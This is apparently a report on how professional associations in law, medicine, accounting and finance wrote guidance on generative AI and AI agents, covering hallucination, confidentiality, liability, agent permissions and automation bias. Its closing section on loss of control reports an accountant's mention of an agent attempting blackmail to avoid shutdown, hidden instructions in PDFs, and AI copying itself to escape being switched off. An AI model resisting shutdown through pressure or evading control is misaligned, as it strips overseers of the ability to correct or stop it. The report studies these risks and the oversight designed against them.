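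CFA Institute fits the prediction well. It published its priorities before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have been a reaction to it, and they changed little afterwards. *Ethical AI in Finance* (Martirosyan and Fortune, 2025), a brief the institute published three years later, still began with bias and explainability. In its letter to IOSCO, CFA Institute complained that the regulators had tied opacity too closely to large language models, when it affects all deep learning.

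FINRA expected firms to practise model risk management, yet it began its list with accuracy and included neither explainability nor herding. FPSB put privacy and explainability first in its introduction, but began a later list of AI's limitations with hallucinations.

A better explanation is the kind of AI that each body's readers use. A fund manager may rely on a model that produces a number, and want to know how the model arrived at it. A planner who uses a chatbot gets text, some of which may be false. Model risk management probably strengthened CFA Institute's focus, but the firms with the most experience of it also tend to use the most complicated models, so these few documents aren't enough to separate the two influences.

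### An adviser drafts a recommendation

Faulhaber and Chaffin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Accounting, Medicine, and Law*, suggested that advisers could use generative AI to produce personalised investment recommendations. Suppose Dana, a certified planner at an American brokerage firm, tries this for a 63-year-old client who has $200,000 in a bond fund. The chatbot recommends moving all of it into a particular share fund and drafts a letter to the client.

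1. **Permission.** Before she starts, Dana reads her firm's AI policy and makes sure that someone has investigated the vendor, as CFP Board advises.
2. **Confidentiality.** She uses a tool that encrypts what she enters, opts out of letting the vendor train on it, and replaces the client's name and account details.
3. **Accuracy.** The draft gives the fund's annual charge as 0.25 per cent. Dana opens the fund's own documents and finds that it is 0.75 per cent, which would cost this client an extra $1,000 a year.
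4. **Suitability.** The client needs $60,000 for house repairs next year, which the chatbot overlooked. Shares could fall just before she has to pay the builder, so Dana leaves that money out of the share fund. The recommendation would have been wrong even if every fact in the draft had been correct.
5. **Reasonable basis.** Dana must be able to explain why the fund suits the other $140,000. She could ask the chatbot for its reasons, but its reply would be more generated text and might not reflect how it arrived at the suggestion. She compares several funds herself.
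6. **Conflicts of interest.** She notices that her firm earns more from the recommended fund than from a cheaper one that is otherwise much the same. Her fiduciary duty is to put the client's interests first, so she recommends the cheaper fund.
7. **Communication.** The draft promises "steady growth", which no share fund can guarantee. FINRA applies the same content standards whether a person or a machine wrote the words, so Dana deletes the promise. She also tells the client how she used AI.
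8. **Records and supervision.** Dana keeps the draft, her research and the final letter in the firm's records. Her supervisor can then check her reasoning, and can also see whether forty other advisers have had the same fund suggested to them that week.

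## Why did the four professions stress different risks?

All four professions treated false output as a leading danger of AI. They differed more over money, legal liability and bias. The table compares eight risks across the guidance described so far, with ratings based on this report's own interpretation. "Central" means a major text put the risk first or built much of its advice around it. "Mentioned" means the risk appeared with less emphasis, and "not found" means it did not appear in any of these texts.

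| Risk | Law | Medicine | Accounting | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Confidentiality | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Bias | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Liability | Not found | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| Fees or payment | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Deskilling | Not found | Not found | Mentioned | Not found |
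| Job loss | Not found | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Fraud and security | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |

Another reader might code some cells differently. Hallucination is coded as central in medicine because the AMA's first response to ChatGPT was a vote on false medical advice, but false answers were only one of seven risks in its later policy. Liability means who pays when AI causes harm, so threats of professional discipline don't count. Over-reliance doesn't count as deskilling, because people can trust a tool too much on the day they start using it. Under payment, the lawyers' texts concern what lawyers charge, while the doctors' texts mostly concern insurers that refuse to pay for care.

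The finance column combines CFA Institute, which stressed bias, with the financial planners' associations, which stressed false output and client data. No row covers opacity or herding, so finance looks more like the other professions in the table than it is.

Academic studies offer only a rough check on these codings. In *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) analysed guidelines and policy statements from 160 organisations, nearly all of them companies, in 14 industries. They read the documents for themes and used software to find each industry's distinctive words. Finance, health care and technology companies were enthusiastic about generative AI. Manufacturers and utilities were more cautious, and worried about job losses, data security and weaker human oversight. None of the four professions made job loss central. The comparison is loose because the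 researchers picked prominent companies, left out any without a policy, and sometimes used a press interview with a company's head in place of a written document.

### Can anyone see the mistake?

One possible explanation is that associations warn about the failures other people notice. In a comparative study of ethics codes, the sociologist Andrew Abbott found that professions enforce their codes mainly where misconduct is visible. A false citation in a court filing is highly visible because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up, the judge can check it too, and the filing is usually a public record. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers reported the missing cases within two weeks.

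A mistake in a medical record can stay hidden much longer. Suppose an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. Nothing happens until another doctor prescribes penicillin three years later, and by then it may be impossible to tell whether the scribe, the doctor or the patient left the allergy out.

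Visibility therefore explains why hallucination is central in law and why lawyers' advice on it focuses on citations. It may also explain why deskilling hardly appears in the table, since a slow loss of skill produces no single event to report.

A scandal like *Mata* doesn't explain why hallucination is central in medicine. Medicine had no comparable scandal, and the AMA's vote came in the same month as the fine in *Mata*. Medical bodies have also addressed hidden errors in notes. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) examined 74 official documents on AI scribes from regulators, governments, medical colleges and health systems. In the guidance that dealt directly with scribes, the clinician's own check was the central safeguard.

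The confidentiality row is a bigger problem for this explanation. Bar associations made confidentiality and fees central, even though failures in both are very hard to notice. A client will rarely find out that an AI company kept a letter, and can't tell from an hourly bill that a chatbot did most of the work.

### Who pays for the mistake?

Perhaps each association stressed the errors its members could be sued for. This fits medicine and accounting. The AMA's trustees called liability one of doctors' most serious concerns, and much of the AICPA's published advice came from the group that insures accountants against claims.

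The job of whoever wrote the guidance explains the liability row better than members' exposure to lawsuits does. Clients can sue lawyers and financial planners too, but liability is not central in either of those columns. The AMA's council on legislation wanted to change the law on who pays. CNA and Aon wanted fewer claims. The ABA's ethics committee interprets conduct rules, and a lawyer who breaks those rules faces discipline whether or not a client sues.

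Exposure to lawsuits also explains little about the other rows. Few clients would sue over a summary they never knew was biased, which might explain why bias is only "mentioned" in three columns, but the same reasoning should make bias minor in finance, where it isn't. Exposure also doesn't explain why the ABA discussed fees at such length.

Research on doctors can't settle the matter. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of studies of doctors' views on AI, found that only three of the studies, or 3 per cent, mentioned malpractice. Results differed among the studies that covered who should be responsible for AI's mistakes. Respondents in a study from Oman favoured sharing liability between doctors and manufacturers, whereas those in an international survey put most of it on doctors.

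The AMA's position on liability also fits poorly with its preferred term for AI, "augmented intelligence". *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a view that the developer is at fault if the software fails despite a doctor using it properly, but the doctor is at fault if the software was only assisting. On that view, a doctor who says that AI only augments a physician's judgement also accepts the blame for its errors. An association concerned only with liability might have preferred to call the software autonomous.

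### Did existing codes supply the categories?

Committees that write AI guidance usually start from an existing code. They give headings to risks that match a duty in the code, and those that don't are easy to leave out. The best evidence comes from American lawyers. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Most recent ABA opinion provides comprehensive ethics guidance on generative AI use* (2024) observed that the states with opinions on generative AI had picked nearly the same rules as the ABA did in Formal Opinion 512. Legal researchers also organise risks by existing duties. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) sorts the consequences of fabricated text under competence, diligence, candour to the court and supervision, which are all duties in the ABA's Model Rules.

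Existing conduct rules explain almost the whole law column. Lawyers have long had rules on confidentiality, honesty to courts and reasonable fees, and each led to a central risk. The fee rules were detailed enough for the ABA's committee to add an exception to its ban on billing for time spent learning AI. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* notes that lawyers may charge for learning a tool that the client specifically asked for, if they agree on this beforehand. No conduct rule requires a profession to keep its trainees employed, and the lawyers' texts don't discuss job loss.

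The risks that accounting bodies stressed match their existing code of ethics fairly well. Confidentiality is one of the five principles in IESBA's code and is central in the table. None of the five concerns fees, which accounting bodies barely discussed. British accounting bodies have said explicitly that the old categories still apply. Seven organisations that share a conduct standard for tax work issued guidance on AI, and ICAEW's *Professional bodies issue AI advice to members* said the ethical principles were the same whether or not a member had used AI. The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), a British umbrella group, wrote that its June 2026 draft, *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence*, was meant to "remind" accountants of their obligations.

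The American accounting texts gave bias little space, even though objectivity is another of the same code's five principles. SAICA did discuss bias under that heading. Codes also don't explain accountants' interest in deepfakes and hackers, which came largely from a technology consultant and the AICPA's technology subsidiary. In medicine, the AMA drew on its long-established ethics code when it addressed disclosure to patients, but its demands on insurers came from years of fighting them over payment.

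A comparison within law also supports this explanation. The ABA's committee started with duties, while the CCBE started with risks and listed a broader range of them. Besides false output and exposed data, eucrim's *CCBE Issues Guidance on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* lists opacity, bias, cybersecurity and unresolved questions about intellectual property. However, the CCBE's guide appeared 15 months after Opinion 512, so the CCBE had more time to learn about the technology. The comparison suggests that the starting point matters but can't show how much.

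Codes also leave committees a lot of choice. A lawyer who can no longer analyse a contract without AI is arguably incompetent, so the duty of competence could have supported a long section on deskilling, but none of the American bar texts described above has one. Codes explain the committees' headings better than they explain the text under them.

### Were the professions defending their territory?

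In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that occupations compete for jurisdiction over problems. A profession must show that it can handle what he called diagnosis, inference and treatment. When a client asks a tax adviser about moving abroad, for example, the adviser works out what kind of tax problem the move creates (diagnosis), reasons about how the rules apply to this client (inference), and recommends a date for the move (treatment). Inference matters most when the case is unusual, because the adviser can't match it to a standard answer.

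New technology can weaken one profession's claim to its work or create work that several professions want. *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name, gives examples of how such contests end: psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement about who does what. Abbott thought professions differ from other occupations in "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas".

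Generative AI threatens more professional work than earlier software did. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of how accounting and law firms used AI to search and sort documents. That AI mainly changed diagnosis and took over tasks that junior staff used to do. A chatbot can also write the advice, and a member of the public can ask for it without hiring anyone.

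If associations were defending their territory, we would expect them to stress risks that make their members look necessary and avoid those that make them look replaceable. Three parts of the medicine column fit this explanation. The AMA attacked insurers' software, which overrides doctors' decisions about treatment. It discussed the replacement of doctors mainly to oppose it. Its definition of a qualified human reviewer excludes nurse practitioners. Concern for patients could justify requiring a reviewer with the right training, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring a physician.

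Finance bodies were also reassuring about replacement. CFP Board, for example, called human planners indispensable in all four of its scenarios. Faulhaber and Chaffin, writing for financial planners, called the human contribution to both planning and accounting irreplaceable because clients need empathy and advice that fits their circumstances. They cited a US government projection that accounting jobs would grow by 4 per cent between 2022 and 2032, but that projection reflects too many influences to show the effect of AI alone.

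Jurisdiction may also explain why the deskilling row is nearly empty. An association that asks the public to trust its members' judgement has little reason to announce that it is getting worse. The exception is accounting, where the AICPA's own magazine warned that trainees might never learn the job.

The accountants' most revealing proposal was to examine other companies' AI systems for a fee, which is annexation in Abbott's sense. The table omits it because it lists only risks, and this was an opportunity. Journal of Management Studies' *How are professionals adapting to the impacts of artificial intelligence?* describes a similar pattern inside firms, where accountants and lawyers replaced tasks they had lost to AI with new services for clients. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *AI and trust in the profession* (2026) asks whether accountants are using AI in a way that preserves the trust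 their profession has earned, which is also what they would be selling to AI companies.

The ABA's advice on fees is the clearest evidence against this explanation. The ABA told lawyers who bill by the hour not to charge clients for time that AI saves, which costs its members money. Fair billing may protect lawyers' reputation and so their jurisdiction, but if that makes the advice territorial, almost any advice would be. The lawyers' silence about job loss is just as ambiguous, since they may have felt safe or preferred not to advertise the threat.

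A related weakness, according to the book's reviewer, is that Abbott described many influences on these contests but gave no formula for weighing them. His theory can therefore show where professions are likely to fight, but not who will win. It is most useful here when a profession's interest differs from the public's, as with fees and nurse practitioners. Those two cases lead to opposite conclusions, so jurisdiction probably shaped the AMA's policy more than the ABA's.

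### A tool, and a person who answers for it

Although they stressed different risks, all four professions treated AI as a tool and held the professional who uses it responsible for the result. Allen (2024), in *Professional associations are reasserting AI guidance*, summed up the advice as a ban on using a language model's text word for word "unless every word is checked". Almost three months later, the ABA issued a less strict opinion that allowed lawyers to check only a sample of contract summaries, but it still held them responsible for the rest. In 2026 the law firm Beale & Co told insurers that professional bodies were moving towards a shared position that AI may assist but the professional remains responsible.

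The frame extends to trainees. According to SAICA's *Professional ethics in the use of Generative AI language*, a trainee accountant can be punished for anything that would be punishable in a full member. CCAB also applied the frame to itself, disclosing in its *AI hub* that it had used AI tools to prepare its draft statement and accepting full responsibility for the contents.

Medicine is a partial exception, because its associations also made demands of people other than their members. The AMA did this in its policies. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (Crowe, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, calls on all three groups to act.

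There is a good case for holding the individual professional responsible. A client who receives bad advice knows who gave it and can complain to someone with the power to act. The professional also knows facts that the developer doesn't, such as the client's plans for next year. And professions can already punish people. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) contrasts medicine, which has malpractice law, licensing and medical boards, with AI development, which had nothing comparable. A rule that blamed only developers would have moved responsibility to the people hardest to hold to account.

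*Becoming, Doing, Being* (Bell and Rogers, 2025) describes another reason, which sociologists call the regulative bargain. The state gives lawyers exclusive rights to certain work and lets them discipline one another. In return, lawyers accept high standards of competence and ethics. If lawyers could excuse a false filing by blaming the software, the public would have less reason to reserve that work for them.

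The main objection is that the frame moves responsibility away from the companies that build the tools. Lawyers in New York and California must understand the risks and benefits of the technology they use. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, pointed out that they can do this only with specific information about each product. It found that no legal AI company had provided that information, so lawyers are responsible for a risk that only the vendor could measure.

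The problem persisted in 2026. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes how a New York State Bar Association committee reviewed the research and questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" could work, but still told lawyers to vet their tools for reliability, accuracy and security.

In a study of AI scribes, Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the idea, common in the official documents, that AI-written text is provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. A signature turns the draft into a medical record but doesn't make it more accurate, and a tired doctor can sign without reading.

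The frame can leave out what developers could do to reduce errors. Suppose 10,000 doctors each sign 20 AI-written notes a day, and 1 per cent of the notes contain a serious error. If the doctors catch 90 per cent of these 2,000 errors, 200 remain each day. To cut that to 100, either the developer must halve the tool's error rate or the doctors must catch 95 per cent of the errors. The developer's fix may be difficult, but it only has to be made once, and it doesn't depend on doctors staying alert at the end of a long shift.

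Associations can fairly say that they have no authority over developers. The ABA can't discipline OpenAI, so its silence about OpenAI in an opinion on lawyers' conduct doesn't excuse the company. But associations can lobby, publish the questions a vendor should answer, and advise members not to buy from vendors who refuse. The AMA did much of this. Its approach also suggests that users and developers can share the blame, since a doctor can be responsible to the patient and still recover some of the cost from the company.

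Many of the people involved seem to prefer sharing responsibility for AI. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals mostly thought that no single person or organisation could be responsible for AI, and that they should share the responsibility. Patients thought the health system or their own clinician should decide whether an algorithm was safe. In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, one doctor called AI "a tool, not a decision maker", and another wanted the company behind the tool to share responsibility for its findings. These are small groups of volunteers, but their answers show that doctors can see AI as a tool without accepting all of the blame.

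The frame also assumes that somebody will read a draft before it is used, and sharing responsibility would not fix that weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that lawyers' existing duties fully cover the use of AI tools that draft documents, but only partly cover the use of agents that file them.

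## What rules did associations set for AI agents?

Associations added controls that apply before an AI agent acts. They named tasks an agent may never do, actions a person must approve first, and files an agent shouldn't be able to open. Most of these texts date from 2026, and several are proposals or frameworks that nobody can yet enforce.

### Why checking the text isn't enough

Guidance on chatbots relied on a professional reading each draft and deciding whether to use it. Florida's courts have a rule that relies on the same review. A lawyer's signature on a pleading (a document that sets out a party's case) now counts as a statement that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI supplied, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*.

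In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of electronic health record companies, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it completes the task, passes it to a person or stops. They argue that hospitals must therefore govern the path an agent takes as well as its answer. For example, an agent could book the right scan for a patient after sending the patient's file to the wrong clinic, and a doctor who checked only the booking would miss the mistake.

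Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a 20-step task has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Real mistakes often aren't independent, because a false date or an invented fact at step three becomes the starting point for step four. California's ethics committee warned in the State Bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that agents can compound hallucinations and that several agents working together can compound bias.

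### What agents may not do for lawyers

The Florida Bar's proposed advisory opinion is the bluntest of these texts. Under it, agents should never take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that requires a lawyer's judgement. Robert reported the proposal on 3 December 2026. The bar's ethics review committee was due to vote the following week. If the committee approves the proposal, the board of governors will probably take a final vote in the spring.

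In 2024, the ABA had already ruled out leaving negotiation to AI. In an opinion that year, The Florida Bar compared relying on generative AI to relying on inexperienced helpers, which suggests supervision as the remedy. An outright ban on certain tasks, such as questioning a witness, goes further because an agent may not do them even under supervision.

Under the proposal, lawyers should also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should warn clients that the prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside AI provider may not be covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure to an opponent. For example, if a client asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement, the other side may be able to obtain that conversation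 and use it as evidence.

The general category is harder to recognise than the two named tasks. For example, choosing which of two clients' hearings to move can require a lawyer's judgement about which case can wait, even though it may look like calendar work.

California's guidance gives more detail on how to set up an agent. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents on its own, communicate with the court or make representations on their behalf. Without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer, an agent may not decide substantive legal questions or give legal advice. The committee told lawyers to limit agents' access to email, client files and calendars, since an agent with standing access to everything could carry one client's secrets into another client's case. It required safeguards and human review before an agent sends client information outside the firm.

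The committee's general principle is that oversight must increase with autonomy. Before using an agent, a lawyer should know when it can act without a prompt, what data it can reach and which safeguards would catch its errors. The lawyer should reassess the agent periodically, because an update can change its behaviour. Junior lawyers must refuse if a supervisor tells them to use an agent in a way that breaks the conduct rules.

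The New York State Bar Association addressed AI agents in Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". It is the last of five guidelines on supervision, after those on junior lawyers and on "nonlawyers, vendors, and automated systems", so an agent is a matter for a firm's managers as well as for the lawyer who uses it. The title is also more practical than a definition based on technology, because a firm can find out whether it has authorised a vendor's product to send, file or pay, even though it may not know whether the product is truly "agentic".

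The association had been teaching lawyers about AI agents for about a year. *The Birth of AI's Next Generation* (Alexander, 2025) announced a course on agents and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes the code. Lawyers who build their own agents this way have no vendor to question or sue.

### Evidence before authority in medicine

The AMA published its governance framework for agents in mid-October 2026. Its premise, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it performs clinical functions and must keep performing well afterwards. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce said the AMA also meant the questions to guide decisions about liability and licensing. Two weeks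 later, the AMA published a framework on liability, which Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, described as building on the association's recent guidance.

This differs from Florida's approach, because a task that an agent may not do today could be permitted once there is good evidence. The AMA had been stricter in June, when its delegates voted to campaign for laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including AI that diagnoses or prescribes. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), such tools would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. They would also have to preserve continuity of care, so that a patient's other clinicians know what has happened.

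The June and October positions are compatible if "authority" means permission that a physician delegates and can revoke, but they conflict if an agent with excellent results could earn the right to act without a physician directing it. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out a licence for AI, which suggests the first reading.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is already testing AI that handles prescriptions. Tyroch noted in her proposal to the AMA that a pilot with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the company Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions independently. The pilot covers nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. In October 2026, a second pilot let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit.

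*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the terms of the acne pilot. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward, and from then on a physician checks a weekly sample.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, the AI informs or advises. At the third, it prepares an order, which a person must authorise for that particular patient. At the fourth, it acts within set limits without approval for each case, and at the fifth, it manages care and adapts as it goes. Nolla's AI moves from the third level to the fourth at patient 101, though the software may not have changed. This is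 why Liu and Liu rate each task within its workflow instead of giving a product one rating.

The staged design is sensible, but 500 patients is a small number for finding rare harms. If the AI made a serious error in one case in 1,000, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500. That may be tolerable for a skin cream, but much less so for a blood thinner, where a rare error can kill.

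The AMA's John Whyte objected to Utah's prescribing experiment in a Salt Lake Tribune opinion article published after the June meeting and before the acne pilot began. He argued that patients and physicians need to trust that such systems have been "rigorously evaluated" before they become part of care. Utah could answer that a pilot with physician review is how to gather that evidence. The AMA's demand for a treating physician's direction is harder for the state to meet, because a new acne patient may have no treating physician, whereas a patient renewing a prescription once had a doctor who chose the drug. The June conditions were less strict than the ban Tyroch had proposed.

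### Brokers and accountants

In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that long chains of steps may be hard to trace afterwards. It also warned that a badly designed goal could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person must be involved, tracking agents' actions and restricting what they can do. Beyond these suggestions, FINRA's enforceable rule on supervision also covers agents.

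In accounting, the advice on agents grew out of computer security. CPA.com and Hartman wanted to limit AI tools' permissions because of hackers and misbehaving software. California's committee also arrived at limiting permissions, but it started from a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Example | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tasks | Florida's proposed ban on depositions and negotiation | Before the agent starts | A permitted task can turn into a forbidden one |
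| Approval before action | California's requirement that a lawyer review every court filing | Just before a chosen step | People may approve without reading |
| Limits on access | California's advice on email, files and calendars | Throughout the task | The agent becomes less useful |
| Logs | FINRA's suggestion that firms track agents' actions | Mostly afterwards | A log can't recall an email |
| A named responsible person | The AMA's treating physician | Before and afterwards | Blame prevents little if the person can't stop the agent |

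In the Florida Bar's example, a lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar. The agent then assigns other agents to review emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and prepare agendas. Suppose the lawyer wants to meet a client, Maria Lopez, to discuss settling her claim.

The first agent searches the lawyer's mailbox for possible dates. It needs only messages about this case, but broad access lets it read every client's mail. Limiting its access works best here, because nobody would notice the extra reading.

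A second agent drafts the agenda. It finds an email in which Lopez says she would accept $80,000, and lists the figure as a discussion topic. This is harmless in a document that only Lopez and her lawyer will see.

A third agent sends the invitations. The opposing lawyer, Mark Lopez, is on the same email thread, and the agent mistakenly invites him and attaches the agenda, which reveals the lowest offer Maria would take. California's guidance calls for human review before a message like this goes out, when Maria's lawyer could still have caught the mistake and prevented the disclosure.

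Suppose an AI agent is arranging dates, and Mark Lopez replies that he can't attend but would settle for $75,000. An agent whose goal is to clear the calendar might accept. Florida's ban on negotiation covers this case, but it only works if someone has configured the agent not to answer such messages, because the agent may not recognise that an exchange about dates has become a negotiation.

When Maria and her lawyer meet, a fourth agent records the conversation, and under Florida's proposal her lawyer should tell her about the recording. The firm can use the log to work out which agent chose the wrong address and what else that agent sent. The lawyer, as the person responsible, has to tell Maria about the disclosure and try to limit the damage.

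### Can one person supervise many fast actions?

Approval did the most good in that example, but requiring it for every action can take too long. If a lawyer's agents take 600 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the lawyer would spend five hours approving them, which is probably longer than the work would have taken without AI. If the agents need approval only for the 30 actions that send something out of the firm or can't be undone, approval takes 15 minutes. But the firm then relies entirely on the limits it set beforehand to control the other 570.

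Research on automation gives reason to doubt even the 15 minutes. Psychologists call people's tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for themselves "automation bias". In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. The gauges were accurate and in plain view, so the students with the aid had stopped looking as carefully.

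Training helps people catch AI errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80 and 20 per cent correctly. All of them could read a scan unaided, like the qualified human whom the AMA wants to check AI, but wrong suggestions still misled them.

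Neither experiment involved agents. Checking the address on an email is easier than reading a mammogram, so a lawyer might do better than the radiologists did. But the radiologists looked at one scan at a time, while someone supervising agents may face a queue of requests that are nearly all fine. Few people will read an email closely after approving 200 correct ones in a row.

Liu and Liu set a demanding standard for approval, requiring authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Clicking "approve all" meets only the first of these requirements. They also propose written records of what a system may do and under which conditions, and would reduce or suspend its authority when those conditions no longer hold. A hospital could, for example, return an agent to case-by-case approval whenever the reviewing doctor is absent or the vendor has just changed the model. This would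 ease the supervisor's burden of noticing trouble in time, though someone would still have to choose the conditions well.

California's committee requires "meaningful" supervision of AI agents but doesn't limit how many one lawyer may run. Given the evidence about automation bias, a person can probably supervise a few consequential decisions well, but not hundreds of small ones. A firm that wants more agents should restrict what each one can access before it asks the same lawyer to approve more decisions.

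## Did the guidance mention loss of control over AI?

The guidance barely mentioned loss of control over AI. A full search of four texts from lawyers', doctors' and accountants' associations found only one short warning that an AI system might resist shutdown. When these associations wrote about control, they usually meant a firm's control of its data or a professional's control of a decision. Some doctors did warn that people might lose control of AI altogether, but in medical journals and through campaign groups.

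### Three meanings of "control"

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. If the vendor keeps copies of the patients' records, the hospital has lost control of its data. If staff accept the agent's cancellations without checking them, the surgeons have lost control of a professional decision. In both cases the hospital can still switch the agent off. Loss of control in the AI safety sense would mean that nobody could switch it off, perhaps because it had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

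In March 2024 Haber, an accountant at KPMG Malta, warned readers of ACCA's magazine that when they enter data into a generative AI system, "all control over where that data is shared and ...". He was worried about confidentiality and firms' liability for a breach, not about runaway AI. Three months later, the AMA's trustees complained that people have few controls over the data they enter into a chatbot. Users often can't ask the provider to delete it or keep it out of future training.

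The AMA's later frameworks, including the one from August 2026, focus mainly on control of decisions. Owens described the August framework as insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. This has some bearing on AI safety because people can lose control passively by handing over too many decisions, and a society in which professionals really decide is less exposed to this risk. But a rule about doctors' decisions can't stop an agent that escapes from its developer's own tests, because no doctor is involved.

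### What a full-text search found

The four texts are the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* (2023) with its explanatory report, the AMA trustees' Board Report 15 of June 2024, Haber's article, and Wesley Hartman's 2026 Journal of Accountancy column on AI risks. The search terms were "existential", "catastrophic", "extinction", "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "shut down".

| Text | Matches | What control means in it |
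|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Resolution 604 | None | People and companies answer in law for what their AI does |
| AMA, Board Report 15 | None | Users' control of their data and doctors' control of clinical decisions |
| Haber, in ACCA's magazine | None | Control of where client data goes |
| Hartman, in the Journal of Accountancy | One near match, "shutting down" | Limits on what an AI tool can access and do |

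Four texts are too small a sample to show that associations never raised the subject elsewhere. CPA.com's 2023 toolkit, for example, listed "AI Alignment" among its technical risks. A word search can also miss an idea expressed in other words, and this one nearly missed Hartman's entry on scheming.

Hartman discussed scheming, such as an agent attempting blackmail to avoid shutdown, between a possible investment bubble and hidden instructions in PDFs. He called it a new concern that researchers were still studying. He advised limiting a tool's access, which is about all an accounting firm can do. But he treated the problem as one of office security, and readers wouldn't learn from his advice that some researchers consider the same behaviour a danger to everyone.

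The AMA's trustees came closest to discussing loss of control in their advice on cybersecurity. They wanted developers and hospitals to watch for departures from an AI system's normal behaviour, and users to learn how to report "suspicious AI behavior". They were thinking of attackers, but the same monitoring might also catch a system that misbehaves without being attacked.

The trustees had certainly seen official documents that went further. They welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose definition of the most powerful models listed evading human control through deception among the dangers. Their report covered what the order meant for health care.

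### The ABA's resolution on human control

Resolution 604 uses broader language about control than most later guidance. The ABA's House of Delegates adopted it on 6 February 2023 and urged developers to keep their AI systems "subject to human authority, oversight, and control". Taken literally, this covers loss of control, since a system nobody can shut down isn't subject to human control.

The sponsors had a narrower concern, that a victim might have nobody to sue if a company could blame its algorithm. They reasoned that an injured person can sue a human being or a corporation, but not a robot or an algorithm, because these are property. They therefore insisted that a person or company be accountable unless it had taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Their examples were decisions about loans, bail, jobs and rented homes.

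This kind of accountability doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the AI, since a company could lose control of a system entirely and still pay for the damage. That would satisfy the sponsors' main concern, but it would be of little help if the damage were too large for any company to pay for.

The resolution's date partly explains its narrow focus. The ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force voted to sponsor it on 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release. The task force's report cites self-driving cars and IBM's Watson winning at *Jeopardy!* as examples of recent progress. The same list includes successful tests of weapons that find and target enemies without human intervention, and the task force added no warning about them.

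The resolution was also aimed at developers and legislators. The task force noted that it did not change lawyers' duties under the conduct rules, and planned to send it to members of Congress, state legislators and company executives. The Maryland State Bar Association's *ABA Guidelines for AI That Maryland Lawyers Should Know* summarised it for members as a list of things AI developers should do. The ABA had a policy on human control of AI more than a year before its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, but the policy included no steps for ordinary lawyers to take.

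### Doctors who warned about human existence

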